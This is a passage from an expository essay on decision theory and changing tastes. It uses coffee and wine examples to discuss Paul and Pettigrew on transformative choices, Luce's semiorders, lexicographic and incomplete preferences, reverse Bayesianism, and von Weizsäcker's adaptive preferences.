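Suppose, using Pettigrew's numbers, that a woman is deciding whether to try Vegemite. Not trying it has a utility of 0, and trying it might have a utility of −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. If she thinks all five are equally likely, the expected utility of trying it is −18, so she should not try it. If her friends' reports lead her to give each positive number a probability of 0.3 and each negative one a probability of 0.05, the expected utility rises to 10.5, so she should try it.

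Paul doubts that other people's reports are good enough for this. Parents may be under pressure to say that they're happy, and it's hard to know which people are enough like oneself to learn from. Pettigrew replies that Bayesians already have ways of discounting unreliable evidence. The coffee drinker would have to discount many reports, because some drinkers, like Alan, pretend to taste more than they do, and people who have paid for a course have a reason to say that it was worth the money. People who got nothing from the course probably don't come to the shop, so the coffee drinker would miss their reports.

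This reply seems right about durian and Vegemite, where a rough guess is better than no guess, but it doesn't address changes in what a person cares about. Paul describes someone who loves her life and thinks of herself as a person without children. All the research indicates, and all her friends tell her, that if she had a child she would come to rate parenthood far above her present life. She therefore has excellent evidence about her later utility. If she simply maximises that utility, Paul says, she has to "replace" her present self with a different one, which looks like a kind of self-alienation. But if she goes by her present preferences, she ignores the person who will live with the result.

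The later self's approval is also suspect, because the experience produced it. Pettigrew discusses this in connection with nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. One test of whether a nudge was legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values. Similarly, if a barista talks a novice into the tasting course and she is later glad she took it, that doesn't prove he did her a favour.

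### Weighing the present self against the later one

Pettigrew agrees that changing values are a real problem for the orthodox theory. He developed his solution during the years he spent wondering whether to adopt a child. He suggests that a person facing a choice that may change her values should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values. She should use her current beliefs about the world, but her utility for each outcome should be a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and possible future selves.

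For the tasting course, we can leave out the past selves and assume the drinker is certain how the course would turn out. Her present self gives the connoisseur's life a utility of 4 and the novice's life a utility of 6. If she takes the course, her later self will give the connoisseur's life 9. If she doesn't, her taste won't change, and her later self will still give the novice's life 6. The present self has weight w, and the later self has weight 1 − w.

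| Choice | Present self's utility | Later self's utility | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 4 | 9 | 4w + 9(1 − w) |
| Don't train | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average for training simplifies to 9 − 5w, which is greater than 6 when w is less than 0.6. With equal weights, training gets 6.5 and she should take the course. If the present self has a weight of 0.7, training gets 5.5 and she should not. Someone who counts only present preferences gives the present self a weight of 1 and will always refuse.

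Pettigrew's own example has the same form. Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now assigns a utility of 3 to the police job and 5 to the conservation job, but a few years in the police would make her value conformity more, raising the police job's utility to 10. If her past self has no weight, she should join the police when her present self's weight is below 5/7.

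The choice therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality alone puts few limits on them. But he thinks later selves deserve more weight the more closely they connect with the present one, for example by sharing memories and values. A future connoisseur who is otherwise much the same person would then count for a lot, and one who had come to look down on her old friends for drinking instant coffee would count for less. This is sensible, but it doesn't determine whether the drinker's present self should get a weight of 0.5 or 0.7, and in her case that difference changes which option she should choose.

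Giving weight to past selves can also have odd results. In an example of Pettigrew's, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has now lost the desire completely. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. If her past self has enough weight, she should join the band, even though she doesn't want to now and doesn't expect to want to later.

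Whether the later taste is finer also makes no difference to the calculation. Suppose another course would teach the drinker to adore the cheapest instant coffee, and that her present self would give that life 4 and her later self 9. She should then take it under exactly the same conditions as the tasting course. Pettigrew can accept this, because he is trying to say how a person should choose given what her selves value, and whether the connoisseur's ranking is better is a separate question. Someone who wants to train because she thinks good coffee has something worth appreciating would probably feel that the calculation leaves out her reason.

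Pettigrew also notes that the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. He proposes describing them finely enough to include everything any of the selves cares about. The novice would have to list the aroma of every cup, though it means nothing to her yet, because it will matter to the connoisseur. She can't be sure her description is fine enough unless she can say what the connoisseur will care about.

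### Are the two selves using the same scale?

The weighted average makes sense only if the connoisseur's 9 and the novice's 6 are on the same scale. But each self's choices between gambles don't fix the zero or the unit of her scale. The connoisseur's numbers would represent her preferences equally well if they were all doubled. Her 9 would then be 18, and training would be the better choice whenever the present self's weight was below about 0.86, instead of 0.6.

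Moving the zero matters just as much. If we subtract 3 from all the connoisseur's numbers, her 9 becomes 6. Training then scores 6 − 2w, so the drinker should refuse the course if her present self has any weight. In a committee whose members stay the same, moving one member's zero would raise or lower every option's score equally, so the choice wouldn't change. But the connoisseur exists only if the drinker trains, so moving her zero changes only the score for training.

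Pettigrew considers several ways of putting the selves on one scale:

- The economist John Harsanyi thought that people could compare lives by empathy. The novice would ask whether she'd rather be herself with a cup of B or the connoisseur with a cup of C. But on Paul's view she can't imagine being the connoisseur, which is why the choice was difficult in the first place.
- The zero-one rule gives each self's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. If someone thinks up a better outcome than any she has considered before, everything below it gets a lower number. Pettigrew objects that people can't make their lives worse just by imagining better ones. Roberts did like his usual sake less after he had tasted better ones, but the rule would lower its score even for someone who went on enjoying it as much as before.
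- We could look for two things that both selves value equally. Aneri might say that joining the police hasn't changed how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Pettigrew answers that she never just eats ice cream. She eats it as a police officer or as a conservation officer, and the value of each of those outcomes has changed.

His own proposal is to compare differences. Suppose that for the novice the gap between B and D is 1. After the course, the drinker judges that the value of a cup of A to her has risen by twice the old gap between B and D, and that the value of a cup of D has not changed. On the novice's scale, A has gone from 1 to 3 and D has stayed at 0. Those two points fix the connoisseur's zero and unit, and her choices between gambles determine the rest of her utilities.

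People seem able to make rough judgments of this kind, such as "I like this far more than I used to". But to make them reliably, the connoisseur has to remember how coffee tasted to her as a novice. Once she has learned to notice the flatness of B, she may no longer be able to recall what it was like to enjoy it without noticing. The novice also needs the comparison before the course, when she hasn't yet had the experience to base it on. She could ask people who have already trained, but she would then be relying on their memories and on their being similar to her.

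If Dietrich and List were right that a fixed weighing relation underlies both stages, their conditions for gambles would supply a common scale. Someone who thinks tastes really change rejects that fixed relation, and so needs another source for the common scale.

### Wanting to want something

Paul and Pettigrew both picture the novice making a single choice, with her old values before it and her new ones after. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks this misdescribes how most people come to love something like music. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that they work towards the new value over a long time and already have some grasp of it when they begin.

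One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love music. The student finds it hard to stay awake during a symphony. She doesn't yet love the music, so she can't be listening for a music lover's reasons. But she isn't listening only to get a good grade either, because she would count a good grade without a love of music as a failure. Callard says that she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a better reason she hopes to understand later. The grade, or a treat after class, may help keep her going in the meantime.

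Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which people pursue something whose value they already understand. Alan's pretending could be either. If he claims to taste tangerine to win the other customers' respect, he is ambitious, and a perfect bluff would give him all he wants. If he claims it while trying to find the tangerine, and is disappointed each time he can't, he is aspiring to taste it.

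On this account, the drinker only has to decide whether to take the next step, and each step teaches her a little more about what she is after. She doesn't have to compare two complete utility functions before her first lesson. This is more realistic than a single choice about a whole life. But small steps can lead her somewhere she would have refused to go at the start, so she may still have reason to ask where the first lesson is likely to lead.

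A sceptic could say that the student is just trusting other people. Her teacher and friends tell her that music is worth the effort, and she acts because she believes them. Patients do the same when they take up painful exercises on a physiotherapist's advice. We could then describe her choice with Pettigrew's formula for Vegemite, using the probability that she will enjoy symphonies, and we wouldn't need a special kind of reason.

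Callard's defender can reply that the student does more than believe her teacher. She treats her own boredom as a shortcoming and tries to hear what she is missing, which someone who merely accepts that a symphony is great need not do. The sceptic can explain some of this too, because the student must learn to hear the music before she can enjoy it, just as a patient who wants to walk again must do the exercises herself. But the patient already wants to walk. If the student already wants the enjoyment, trust in her teacher explains her effort well enough. Most people who sign up for a coffee tasting are probably in this position.

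Testimony has less influence on someone who doesn't yet want what it promises. The woman without children in Paul's example believes everything that parents tell her and still doesn't want to be one. If someone like her gradually comes to care about being a parent, something other than the reports must have caused the change, since she believed them all along. We could learn more from what a learner does when the reports turn out to be false. Suppose that halfway through the course the barista admits he invented the tasting notes. A drinker who was relying only on his word no longer has a reason to continue, but one who has begun to notice something in the coffee herself might stay to find out what it is.

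## The view that some preferences escape every utility function

The views so far disagree about how a novice becomes a connoisseur, but they all allow the drinker a utility function at each stage. She can have one only if her ranking at that stage is complete and transitive over a known set of options. Real drinkers may not meet these conditions, because they miss small differences, find some pairs of drinks impossible to rank, and don't know that some options exist. Even a drinker whose ranking is complete and transitive may have no utility function if she refuses to trade one quality for another.

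### Differences too small to taste

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive. In his best-known example, which Suzuki (2010) retells in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose we prepare 401 cups, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, up to five cubes. He can't tell any cup from the next, so he is indifferent between the two, but he still prefers the first cup to the last.

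No utility function can represent his preferences. Tied options must get the same number, so each cup must get the same number as the next, and the first must get the same number as the last. But he prefers the first cup to the last, so the first must also get a higher number.

Three cups are enough to show the problem. Suppose they contain 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 cubes of sugar, and the drinker prefers less of it but notices only differences larger than her threshold.

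| Threshold | 1.0 against 1.3 | 1.3 against 1.6 | 1.0 against 1.6 | Is there a utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | tie | tie | tie | yes |
| 0.5 | tie | tie | prefers 1.0 | no |
| 0.2 | prefers 1.0 | prefers 1.3 | prefers 1.0 | yes |

If practice lowers her threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, her preferences become easier to represent. But a beginner with a threshold of 0.7 also has a utility function, which gives all three cups the same number. So a beginner may lose her utility function as she improves and then get one back.

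Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. A strict preference is a semiorder if it meets three conditions:

- No option is preferred to itself.
- If w is preferred to x, and y to z, then w is preferred to z or y is preferred to x.
- If w is preferred to x, and x to y, then any option z is either worse than w or better than y.

The last condition makes sense in terms of thresholds. If w is preferred to x and x to y, then w and y are more than two thresholds apart, so z can't be within one threshold of both.

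The repair is to add the threshold to the utility function. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, with finitely many options, a strict preference is a semiorder if and only if there is a function u and a positive number δ such that

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

For the three cups, we can set u to minus the number of cubes and δ to 0.5. The cup with one cube is then preferred to the cup with 1.6 cubes because −1.0 is greater than −1.6 + 0.5. In Luce's own version, the just-noticeable difference can vary with the level of utility.

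Luce also showed how to recover a finer ranking from the coarse one. The finer ranking puts a above b if a beats some third option that b only ties with, or if some third option beats b but only ties with a. At a threshold of 0.5, the cup with 1.0 cubes beats the one with 1.6, but the cup with 1.3 only ties with the one with 1.6, so 1.0 goes above 1.3. And 1.3 goes above 1.6, because 1.0 beats 1.6 but only ties with 1.3. This is the ranking the drinker will have when her threshold falls to 0.2. If experience only lowers her threshold, we can therefore work out the connoisseur's ranking from the novice's, which we couldn't do on the attribute view.

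*Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016) uses supermarket scanner records of 494 households' food purchases to estimate each household's threshold, meaning how much larger a bundle must be to be noticeably better. For 396 of the households, no utility function that ranks more food as better could explain all the purchases. For half of these, a threshold of about 7% or less was enough to explain them. However, as Dziewulski points out, any set of choices fits the model if the threshold is large enough. The 7% may therefore include mistakes and passing moods as well as failures to notice. A family that acquired a taste for better coffee halfway through the records could also appear to have trouble telling bundles apart.

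A threshold also can't explain every failure to rank. Suppose a drinker's ideal is two sugar cubes. She prefers 1.5 cubes to 1, and 2.5 to 3, but she can't rank a cup that is too bitter against one that is too sweet. The second condition requires her to prefer 1.5 to 3 or 2.5 to 1, but she has neither preference. She can't rank these cups because they are wrong in different ways, and a sharper palate might not help.

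### When one attribute always comes first

Suppose the connoisseur always prefers the more aromatic of two coffees, however bitter it is, and considers mildness only when they are equally aromatic. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. She ranks the four coffees from earlier A, C, B, D, with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. A drinker who gives aroma two points and mildness one would have the same utilities. So we can't tell from her ranking of these four coffees whether she refuses to trade aroma for mildness or just gives aroma more weight.

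The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that lexicographic preferences have no utility function when both attributes vary continuously. Dean gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*.

1. Suppose there is a utility function u. For every level of aroma, take a bitter coffee and a mild one. The mild one is better, so the two utilities mark off an interval on the number line.
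2. Now take a slightly higher level of aroma. Even the bitter coffee at this level is better than the mild one at the lower level, so the new interval lies entirely above the old one. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so we can pick a different fraction for each level of aroma.
4. But mathematicians can put all the fractions in a list, with a first, a second and so on, and no such list can include every point on a continuous scale. There aren't enough fractions, so u can't exist.

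If the drinker scores aroma in whole numbers, a utility function can represent her preferences. With mildness running from 0 to 1, she can use u = aroma + mildness/2, because mildness can add at most half a point, which is less than any difference between aroma scores. Real tasters can distinguish only so many levels of aroma, so it may seem that Debreu's result could never apply to them.

Even with only four coffees, the problem returns when she chooses between gambles. Suppose she cares first about her chance of getting an aromatic cup, and considers her chance of a mild one only to break ties. Both chances can take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof applies again. She would give up a guaranteed mild cup to raise her chance of an aromatic one from 50% to 50.001%. Hardly anyone would do this, which suggests that people who say aroma comes first usually mean that they give it a large weight.

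John Chipman proposed in 1960 representing preferences with an ordered list of utility functions, where the first function that gives two options different values decides between them. For someone who really does put any gain in aroma ahead of any gain in mildness, the list has two entries, aroma and then mildness. Mandler (2020) notes in *The lexicographic method in preference theory* that every complete and transitive preference can be represented by an ordered list of utility functions.

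Mandler also argues that having a utility function is a poor test of how simple a preference is. He instead counts the yes-or-no criteria a person would need to apply in sequence to produce the ranking. Ten criteria are enough to rank 1,000 coffees without ties, even though there are 499,500 pairs to compare, because ten answers can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. He calls a preference concise if it needs fewer criteria than it has ranks, counting tied options as one rank. Preferences like those Debreu studied have no utility function but need far fewer criteria than they have ranks. A connoisseur without a utility function may therefore still have simple preferences.

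Strict priority can cause a worse problem when the drinker doesn't notice small differences. Suppose she compares aroma first, but notices only differences above 0.5, and decides by mildness when she notices none.

| Coffee | Aroma | Mildness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 3 |
| Y | 1.3 | 2 |
| Z | 1.6 | 1 |

She prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, because the first coffee in each pair is milder and she can't taste the difference in aroma. But she can taste the difference in aroma between X and Z, and she prefers Z. Her strict preferences form a cycle, so neither a threshold nor an ordered list of utility functions can represent them. Training would remove the cycle, because with a threshold of 0.2 she would notice every difference in aroma and rank the coffees Z, Y, X.

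### Two wines she can't rank

A connoisseur may know an excellent Riesling and an excellent Burgundy very well and rank neither above the other. As with the Ethiopian and Sumatran coffees earlier, this isn't an ordinary tie if they still wouldn't prefer a slightly better vintage of the Burgundy to the Riesling.

A threshold could still explain this. At a threshold of 0.5, the cup with 1.3 cubes of sugar ties with both of the others, although one is noticeably better than the other. A stricter test is to improve the Burgundy twice, noticeably each time. The last semiorder condition then requires the Riesling to be worse than the best Burgundy or better than the ordinary one. If she still can't rank it against any of the three, a threshold can't explain why.

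A set of utility functions can represent such a gap. The rule is that x is at least as good as y if and only if every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. Suppose the connoisseur judges wine by two standards, one that favours freshness and another that favours depth:

| Wine | Utility by the freshness standard | Utility by the depth standard |
|---|---|---|
| Riesling | 10 | 6 |
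| Ordinary Burgundy | 7 | 9 |
| Better Burgundy | 8 | 10 |
| Best Burgundy | 9 | 11 |

Both functions rank the three Burgundies in the same order, so she does too. For each Burgundy, the functions differ on whether it ranks above the Riesling, so she leaves those pairs unranked. Two wines would be truly tied only if each function assigned them equal numbers.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to expected utility theory that doesn't assume people can compare every pair of options. Without completeness, we can often still find a single function that always gives the preferred option a higher number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference. If we added up the two columns, for example, the Riesling and the ordinary Burgundy would each get 16, which would look like a tie.

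A set of functions avoids this loss of information. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over gambles even when those preferences are incomplete, if they satisfy the other standard axioms and the possible prizes meet a technical condition. One gamble is then at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function. They also proved that the set is unique in a certain sense, though not completely. Adding the average of the two wine functions, for example, would change nothing, because the average favours a wine whenever both functions do.

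Under this rule, she may strictly prefer one wine to another even though one of the functions gives them the same number. If two Burgundies are equally deep and one is fresher, she prefers the fresher one, but the depth function ties them. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) worked out which preferences over gambles have a compact set of functions that each preserve every strict preference and every tie.

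People can pick something without preferring it, as when they take one of two identical tins from a shelf. This counts against a reply that a defender of completeness might make, that the connoisseur has to drink something and whatever she picks is what she prefers. If she picks the Riesling today and the Burgundy tomorrow, and a small discount on either makes no difference, it would be odd to say that she prefers each in turn.

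A better argument for completeness is that gaps in her ranking can lead her into bad trades. Suppose she owns the Riesling, and a friend offers to swap it for the ordinary Burgundy. She ranks neither above the other, so she agrees. He then offers a poorer Riesling, with utilities of 9 and 5, for the Burgundy. She can't rank those two either, so she agrees again. She now has a worse Riesling than her original by both standards. Her taste never changed, unlike that of the novice who paid twice to keep the same bag of coffee.

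She can protect herself by never accepting a wine worse than one she has already given up. That seems reasonable, but her choice between the Burgundy and the poorer Riesling would then depend on what she used to own. We can use the set of functions to identify which swaps make her worse off, but we also need a rule like this to predict what she will do.

### Options the novice doesn't have

Most coffee on a specialty menu is either "washed", where the producer removes the fruit before drying the beans, or "natural", where the beans dry inside the fruit. Natural coffee often tastes fruitier. For a novice who has never heard of this distinction, both are the same option, "coffee".

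Suppose a novice gives coffee a utility of 5 and tea 4. Once she is a connoisseur, she gives natural coffee 7, tea 4 and washed coffee 3. Her old preference for coffee over tea has neither survived nor reversed, because she now prefers natural coffee to tea and tea to washed coffee. Her old utility function has no numbers for washed and natural coffee.

An observer who knows about both kinds can fill in the novice's function by giving each a 5, as the earlier table did for coffees that differed in an aroma she didn't notice. This convenient method treats the novice as indifferent between two things she has never thought of comparing. It also doesn't help her make plans, because she can't fill in numbers for distinctions she doesn't know about.

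Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how a person's beliefs should change when she becomes aware of new possibilities. In an earlier version of the paper, they distinguish between becoming aware of new consequences, new acts, and new links between known acts and consequences. In each case, the relative probabilities she assigns to the old possibilities stay the same.

For example, suppose the novice thinks there is a 60% chance that the next cup will taste strong and a 40% chance that it will taste weak. She then learns that coffee can also taste of fermented fruit, and gives this a probability of 20%. She has to keep strong and weak in their old ratio of three to two, so their probabilities fall to 48% and 32%. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, which rules out possibilities and scales up the rest. If she later found out that this café never served the fruity kind,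 Bayes' rule would take her back to 60% and 40%.

If the new distinction splits the old possibilities instead, each old possibility keeps its total probability. Suppose she learns that strong and weak cups can each be washed or natural. Strong washed and strong natural must still total 60%, but the split could be 30% and 30%, or 50% and 10%. The rule doesn't determine how to divide an old probability, just as it didn't determine the 20% for fermented fruit.

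Keeping the old proportions seems wrong when the new possibility explains something she has already noticed. Suppose her coffee tastes of wine. She knows only fresh and spoiled coffee, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that it has spoiled. Then she learns that some good coffee tastes of wine because of how the producer dried it. She should now be less sure that hers has spoiled, but she can't be if fresh and spoiled have to keep their old ratio of one to four. Karni and Vierø's defenders could say that she has learned two things, that natural coffee exists and that it tastes of wine, and that she should treat the second as ordinary evidence. But people usually learn of a new possibility by being told something about it.

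The model also keeps part of her utility function fixed. Karni and Vierø's axiom of "invariant risk preferences" requires that her ranking of gambles not depend on which acts she is considering. If the novice was indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between cocoa and water, she should still be indifferent after learning about natural coffee. Tea therefore stays halfway between cocoa and water on her scale, but natural coffee could go anywhere, even above cocoa or below water.

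It is also unclear what should happen to the old 5 for "coffee". The average of 7 and 3 is 5, so perhaps she had been treating coffee as an even gamble between the two kinds without knowing it. Or perhaps every cup she had drunk was washed, so the 5 was her utility for washed coffee, which she now likes less.

In a 2012 version, Karni and Vierø connected the stages with a different axiom, motivated by the idea that people have unchanging preferences about satisfying their basic needs, which is close to Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are stable. This motivation works well for someone who drinks coffee to wake up, since new kinds of coffee are just new ways of doing so. It is less convincing for someone whose interest in fermented fruit began when she first tasted it. The model describes the discovery of new options well, but it leaves out changes in taste among old ones. If the novice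 already has both coffees as options, the 2013 axiom rules out the reversal between B and C, because the reversal would change her ranking of old prizes.

In later work, Karni and Vierø (2014) consider people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. They use a person's choices to derive how likely she thinks such a discovery is and what utility she assigns to consequences that she can't describe and that may not exist. A novice deciding whether to take a tasting course could then include "something about coffee I don't know about yet" among the possible results. But the utility she assigns it can only reflect her present attitude to the unknown, such as curiosity or caution, not what natural coffee will be worth to her once she has tasted it.

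### Problems that experience cures and problems it creates

Experience probably helps most with the problem of thresholds, because a drinker who can taste smaller differences has fewer false ties. But connoisseurs also seek out harder comparisons. Someone who has learned to taste a difference of 0.2 may start buying coffees that differ by 0.1, and neighbouring cups will tie again. She would have a utility function that ranked all 401 cups in Luce's series only if her threshold fell below a hundredth of a cube of sugar.

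Experience could either remove or create strict priorities. A beginner might refuse anything bitter and then learn to accept some bitterness for the sake of aroma. A connoisseur might start refusing anything that isn't fresh. Neither change is likely to matter much for whether a utility function can represent these preferences, since each person is choosing from a finite set of options.

Experience is most likely to create a problem by opening gaps in a person's preferences. It also closes some gaps, because a person who can't rank two wines may not have drunk enough of either. But suppose the novice judges wine only by freshness and ranks all four wines, with the Riesling first. If she then learns to value depth as well, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other, she has both functions in the table and can no longer rank the Riesling against the Burgundies. Adding a function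 to the set can never reverse a strict preference, but it can turn one into a gap. On this account, she has lost some of her preferences by learning more about wine, which is neither a refinement nor a reversal.

Once a coffee drinker learns to distinguish washed from natural coffee, she has to compare each with everything else she drinks, and for some pairs she may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. A connoisseur can therefore have fewer ties than a novice but more unranked pairs. An experimenter who makes her choose every time would see only that the ties had gone.

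## Whether writing experience into the utility function explains anything

Suppose that, unlike in the last section, the drinker's ranking of the four coffees is complete and transitive at every stage. No utility function over the coffees alone fits her rankings both as a novice and as a connoisseur, but one that also depends on what she drank before can fit both, and every stage in between. We can then say that she has had the same utility function all her life, though it is harder to show that this function explains how she became a connoisseur.

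### One function for every history

A history h is a record of everything the drinker has consumed so far. If there are finitely many options, and her ranking of them is complete and transitive at every history, then a single function u(x, h) represents all her rankings. At each history h, u(x, h) is greater than u(y, h) if she prefers x to y, and the two are equal if she is indifferent.

To prove this, for each option x and history h, let u(x, h) be the number of options that she ranks strictly below x at h. We already know that counting in this way represents a single complete and transitive ranking, so u represents her ranking at each history. The values for different histories can't conflict, because u(B, h) and u(B, h′) are separate numbers.

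If we assign utilities by counting, coffee A gets a 2 for the novice and a 3 for the connoisseur. But as with the columns of the earlier tables, we can rescale the numbers for each history separately without changing any of her choices, so the novice's 2 could be 200. We therefore can't use u(x, h) to tell whether the connoisseur gets more out of a cup than the novice did.

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) deals with this by splitting the change in a person's utility over time into two parts. The first comes from changes in what she consumes, judged by her taste at that moment. If a novice switches from D to B, this part is positive, and we can call the switch an improvement. The second comes from changes in her taste, as when she keeps drinking A and its utility number rises or falls. Von Weizsäcker gives this part no economic meaning because it depends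 on how we happened to scale the two histories.

The function can also fit any pattern of change. We can rank four coffees in 75 ways if we allow ties, and u(x, h) could represent any of these rankings after the first cup and any other after the second. It could represent a connoisseur, but also a drinker who loved aroma after an even number of cups and hated it after an odd number.

Complete histories cause a further problem because they never repeat. Every cup makes the record longer, so the drinker makes at most one choice at each history. A function that gives the coffee she picked a 1 and all the others a 0 would fit whatever she did. We couldn't even detect intransitive preferences, since that would take several choices at the same history. To test anything, we have to treat some histories as alike.

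Sometimes we can't tell from someone's purchases whether her taste has changed. Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, give an example of a person who divides a budget over three periods. Suppose a drinker has $100 for coffee over three years and plans to spend $40, $30 and $30. After the first year her taste changes, and she divides the remaining $60 into $40 and $20. With the utility functions in the example, the shares don't depend on prices, so someone who had always wanted to spend 40%, 40% and 20% would buy exactly the same coffee. Donaldson and Selden conclude that we can neither confirm nor refute a change of taste from purchases unless we restrict the preferences people may have. If the drinker had told us her plan at the start, though, we would have seen her depart from it. *On Integrability and Changing Tastes* (Kannai,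 Selden and Wei, 2015) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for purchases over time to fit a set of changing utility functions.

### Where tastes settle

Von Weizsäcker wanted to know whether economists can still judge an economy by people's preferences if it shapes those preferences. He compared this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod might still be useful if we knew how its length changed. So he looked for a function that doesn't depend on history and describes where a person's changing tastes lead.

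The simplest version is the "class room model" in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013), where a person's taste this month depends only on what she consumed last month. An improvement sequence is a series of switches in which she prefers each new option to the one she is used to at the time. A long-run utility function, L, gives option y a higher number than option x if and only if an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

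There may be no such function. Suppose a drinker's ranking of three coffees depends on which one she is used to:

| Used to | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | x | z |
| y | z | y | x |
| z | x | z | y |

She moves from x to y, then to z, and back to x. L would have to assign y a higher value than x, z a higher value than y, and x a higher value than z, which is impossible. Yet her ranking in each row is complete and transitive, so a history-dependent function u(x, h) still represents all three rows.

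If each switch costs 50 cents, she ends up with her original coffee and $1.50 less. She approves of every switch, both before she makes it and after she has got used to the new coffee, whereas the novice who paid twice to keep the same bag of C came to regret her first swap.

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences "adaptive" if a person who is used to x but prefers y still prefers y to x once she is used to y. For example, if someone with adaptive preferences lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there and got used to it. Fixed tastes are also adaptive in this sense, because getting used to something doesn't change them.

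The drinker whose choices form a circle also has adaptive preferences, so adaptive preferences alone don't rule out circles. Von Weizsäcker proves that they rule out circles under further assumptions. The options must be baskets of goods in continuously varying quantities, more of every good must always be better, and a small enough change in the baskets or in taste must never undo a strict preference. An indifference curve joins baskets that a person ranks equally, and he also restricts how the curves for different tastes can cross. Three separate coffees don't meet these conditions, and he notes that his 2005 theorem doesn't carry over directly to goods that come only in whole units.

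He also gives a much shorter argument, which assumes that we can compare utilities across histories and that a person never enjoys a thing more than when she is used to it. Suppose a drinker who is used to x gets a utility of 5 from it. She switches to y, which gives her 6 at first and 7 once she is used to it. Then she switches to z, which gives her 8. She will never switch back to x, because the most she can get from it is 5.

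The argument assumes that every option is most enjoyable to people who are used to it. No choice of scales for the three histories makes this true of the drinker who goes round in a circle. So requiring that some choice of scales satisfy the assumption rules out some patterns of change, even though we can rescale each history freely.

Von Weizsäcker also proves, in the other direction, that if there are no circles and a person with a given budget always ends up buying the same things whatever her initial taste, then L exists and her preferences are adaptive. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he sums up his theorems as showing that improvement sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

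Coffees B and C raise a different problem. Suppose a drinker used to B prefers B, and a drinker used to C prefers C. Their preferences are adaptive, but no improvement sequence leads from either coffee to the other. Which coffee someone settles on depends on which she starts with, as with fans and non-fans of music. L could only give the two coffees the same number, although nobody used to either one is indifferent between them. The tie would mean only that following their preferences doesn't lead people from one coffee to the other.

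Adding more options may solve this problem. Suppose the shop also sells blends of the two beans. Someone used to B might like a blend with 10% of C slightly better than pure B, then one with 20%, and so on until she reaches pure C and never wants to go back. L would then rank C above B, although she would have refused a cup of C at the start. Von Weizsäcker suggests that in such a case we could consider C superior "in a certain sense".

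That sense depends on his "improvement axiom", the assumption that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even if they know their tastes will change on the way. He thinks this is a weak assumption, but a novice who thinks fussing over coffee wastes a morning might reject it. She could like the 10% blend and still refuse it because she expects it to turn her into someone who fusses over coffee.

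### The dispute over long-run utility

Von Weizsäcker first published a result of this kind in 1971, for two goods. Four years earlier, W. M. Gorman had shown that long-run purchases fit a utility function only under strict conditions, according to a survey of this work in Day's *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (1986). Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976) gave a counterexample to a conjecture in von Weizsäcker's paper.

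Pollak assumed that habits depend linearly on past consumption and that purchases of each good change linearly with income. He found that a long-run utility function exists if and only if the long-run purchases could have come from short-run utility that is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each good. This condition is demanding because utility isn't additive when, for example, having milk makes another cup of coffee more valuable.

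Von Weizsäcker says that many theorists thought his 1971 result could not extend beyond two goods, and that nobody in economic theory followed it up. His 2005 theorem covers any number of goods, but it assumes that no path of improvements leads back to its starting point. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Pollak. When Pollak's condition fails and there is no long-run utility function, at least one of von Weizsäcker's assumptions must fail too, and the assumption about paths is an obvious candidate.

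Day doubts that tastes settle down in general. In one of his models, a person divides her income between two goods, and the share she spends on the first depends on the share she spent last time:

next share = r × (last share) × (1 − last share)

A little experience of the good increases her taste for it, but a lot reduces that taste. The number r grows with the square of her income. If r is 1.5, her share settles at one third. If r is 3.2, her share eventually alternates between about 51% and 80%. If r is between about 3.57 and 4, her share can keep changing without ever repeating. Day uses a similar model to explain why someone might drink little for long periods and then binge.

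The person in Day's model has a complete and transitive ranking each time she buys something, so a function u(x, h) can represent her preferences whether her spending settles, alternates or never repeats. But we can predict her next share from r and her last share, and we couldn't predict it from knowing only that some u(x, h) exists.

Day thinks the pursuit of variety is so widespread that we should reject the existence of long-run utility functions out of hand. That seems too strong, because some people always buy the same coffee, and those who alternate between two coffees may have a stable taste for alternating.

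### Whether "utility function" still means anything

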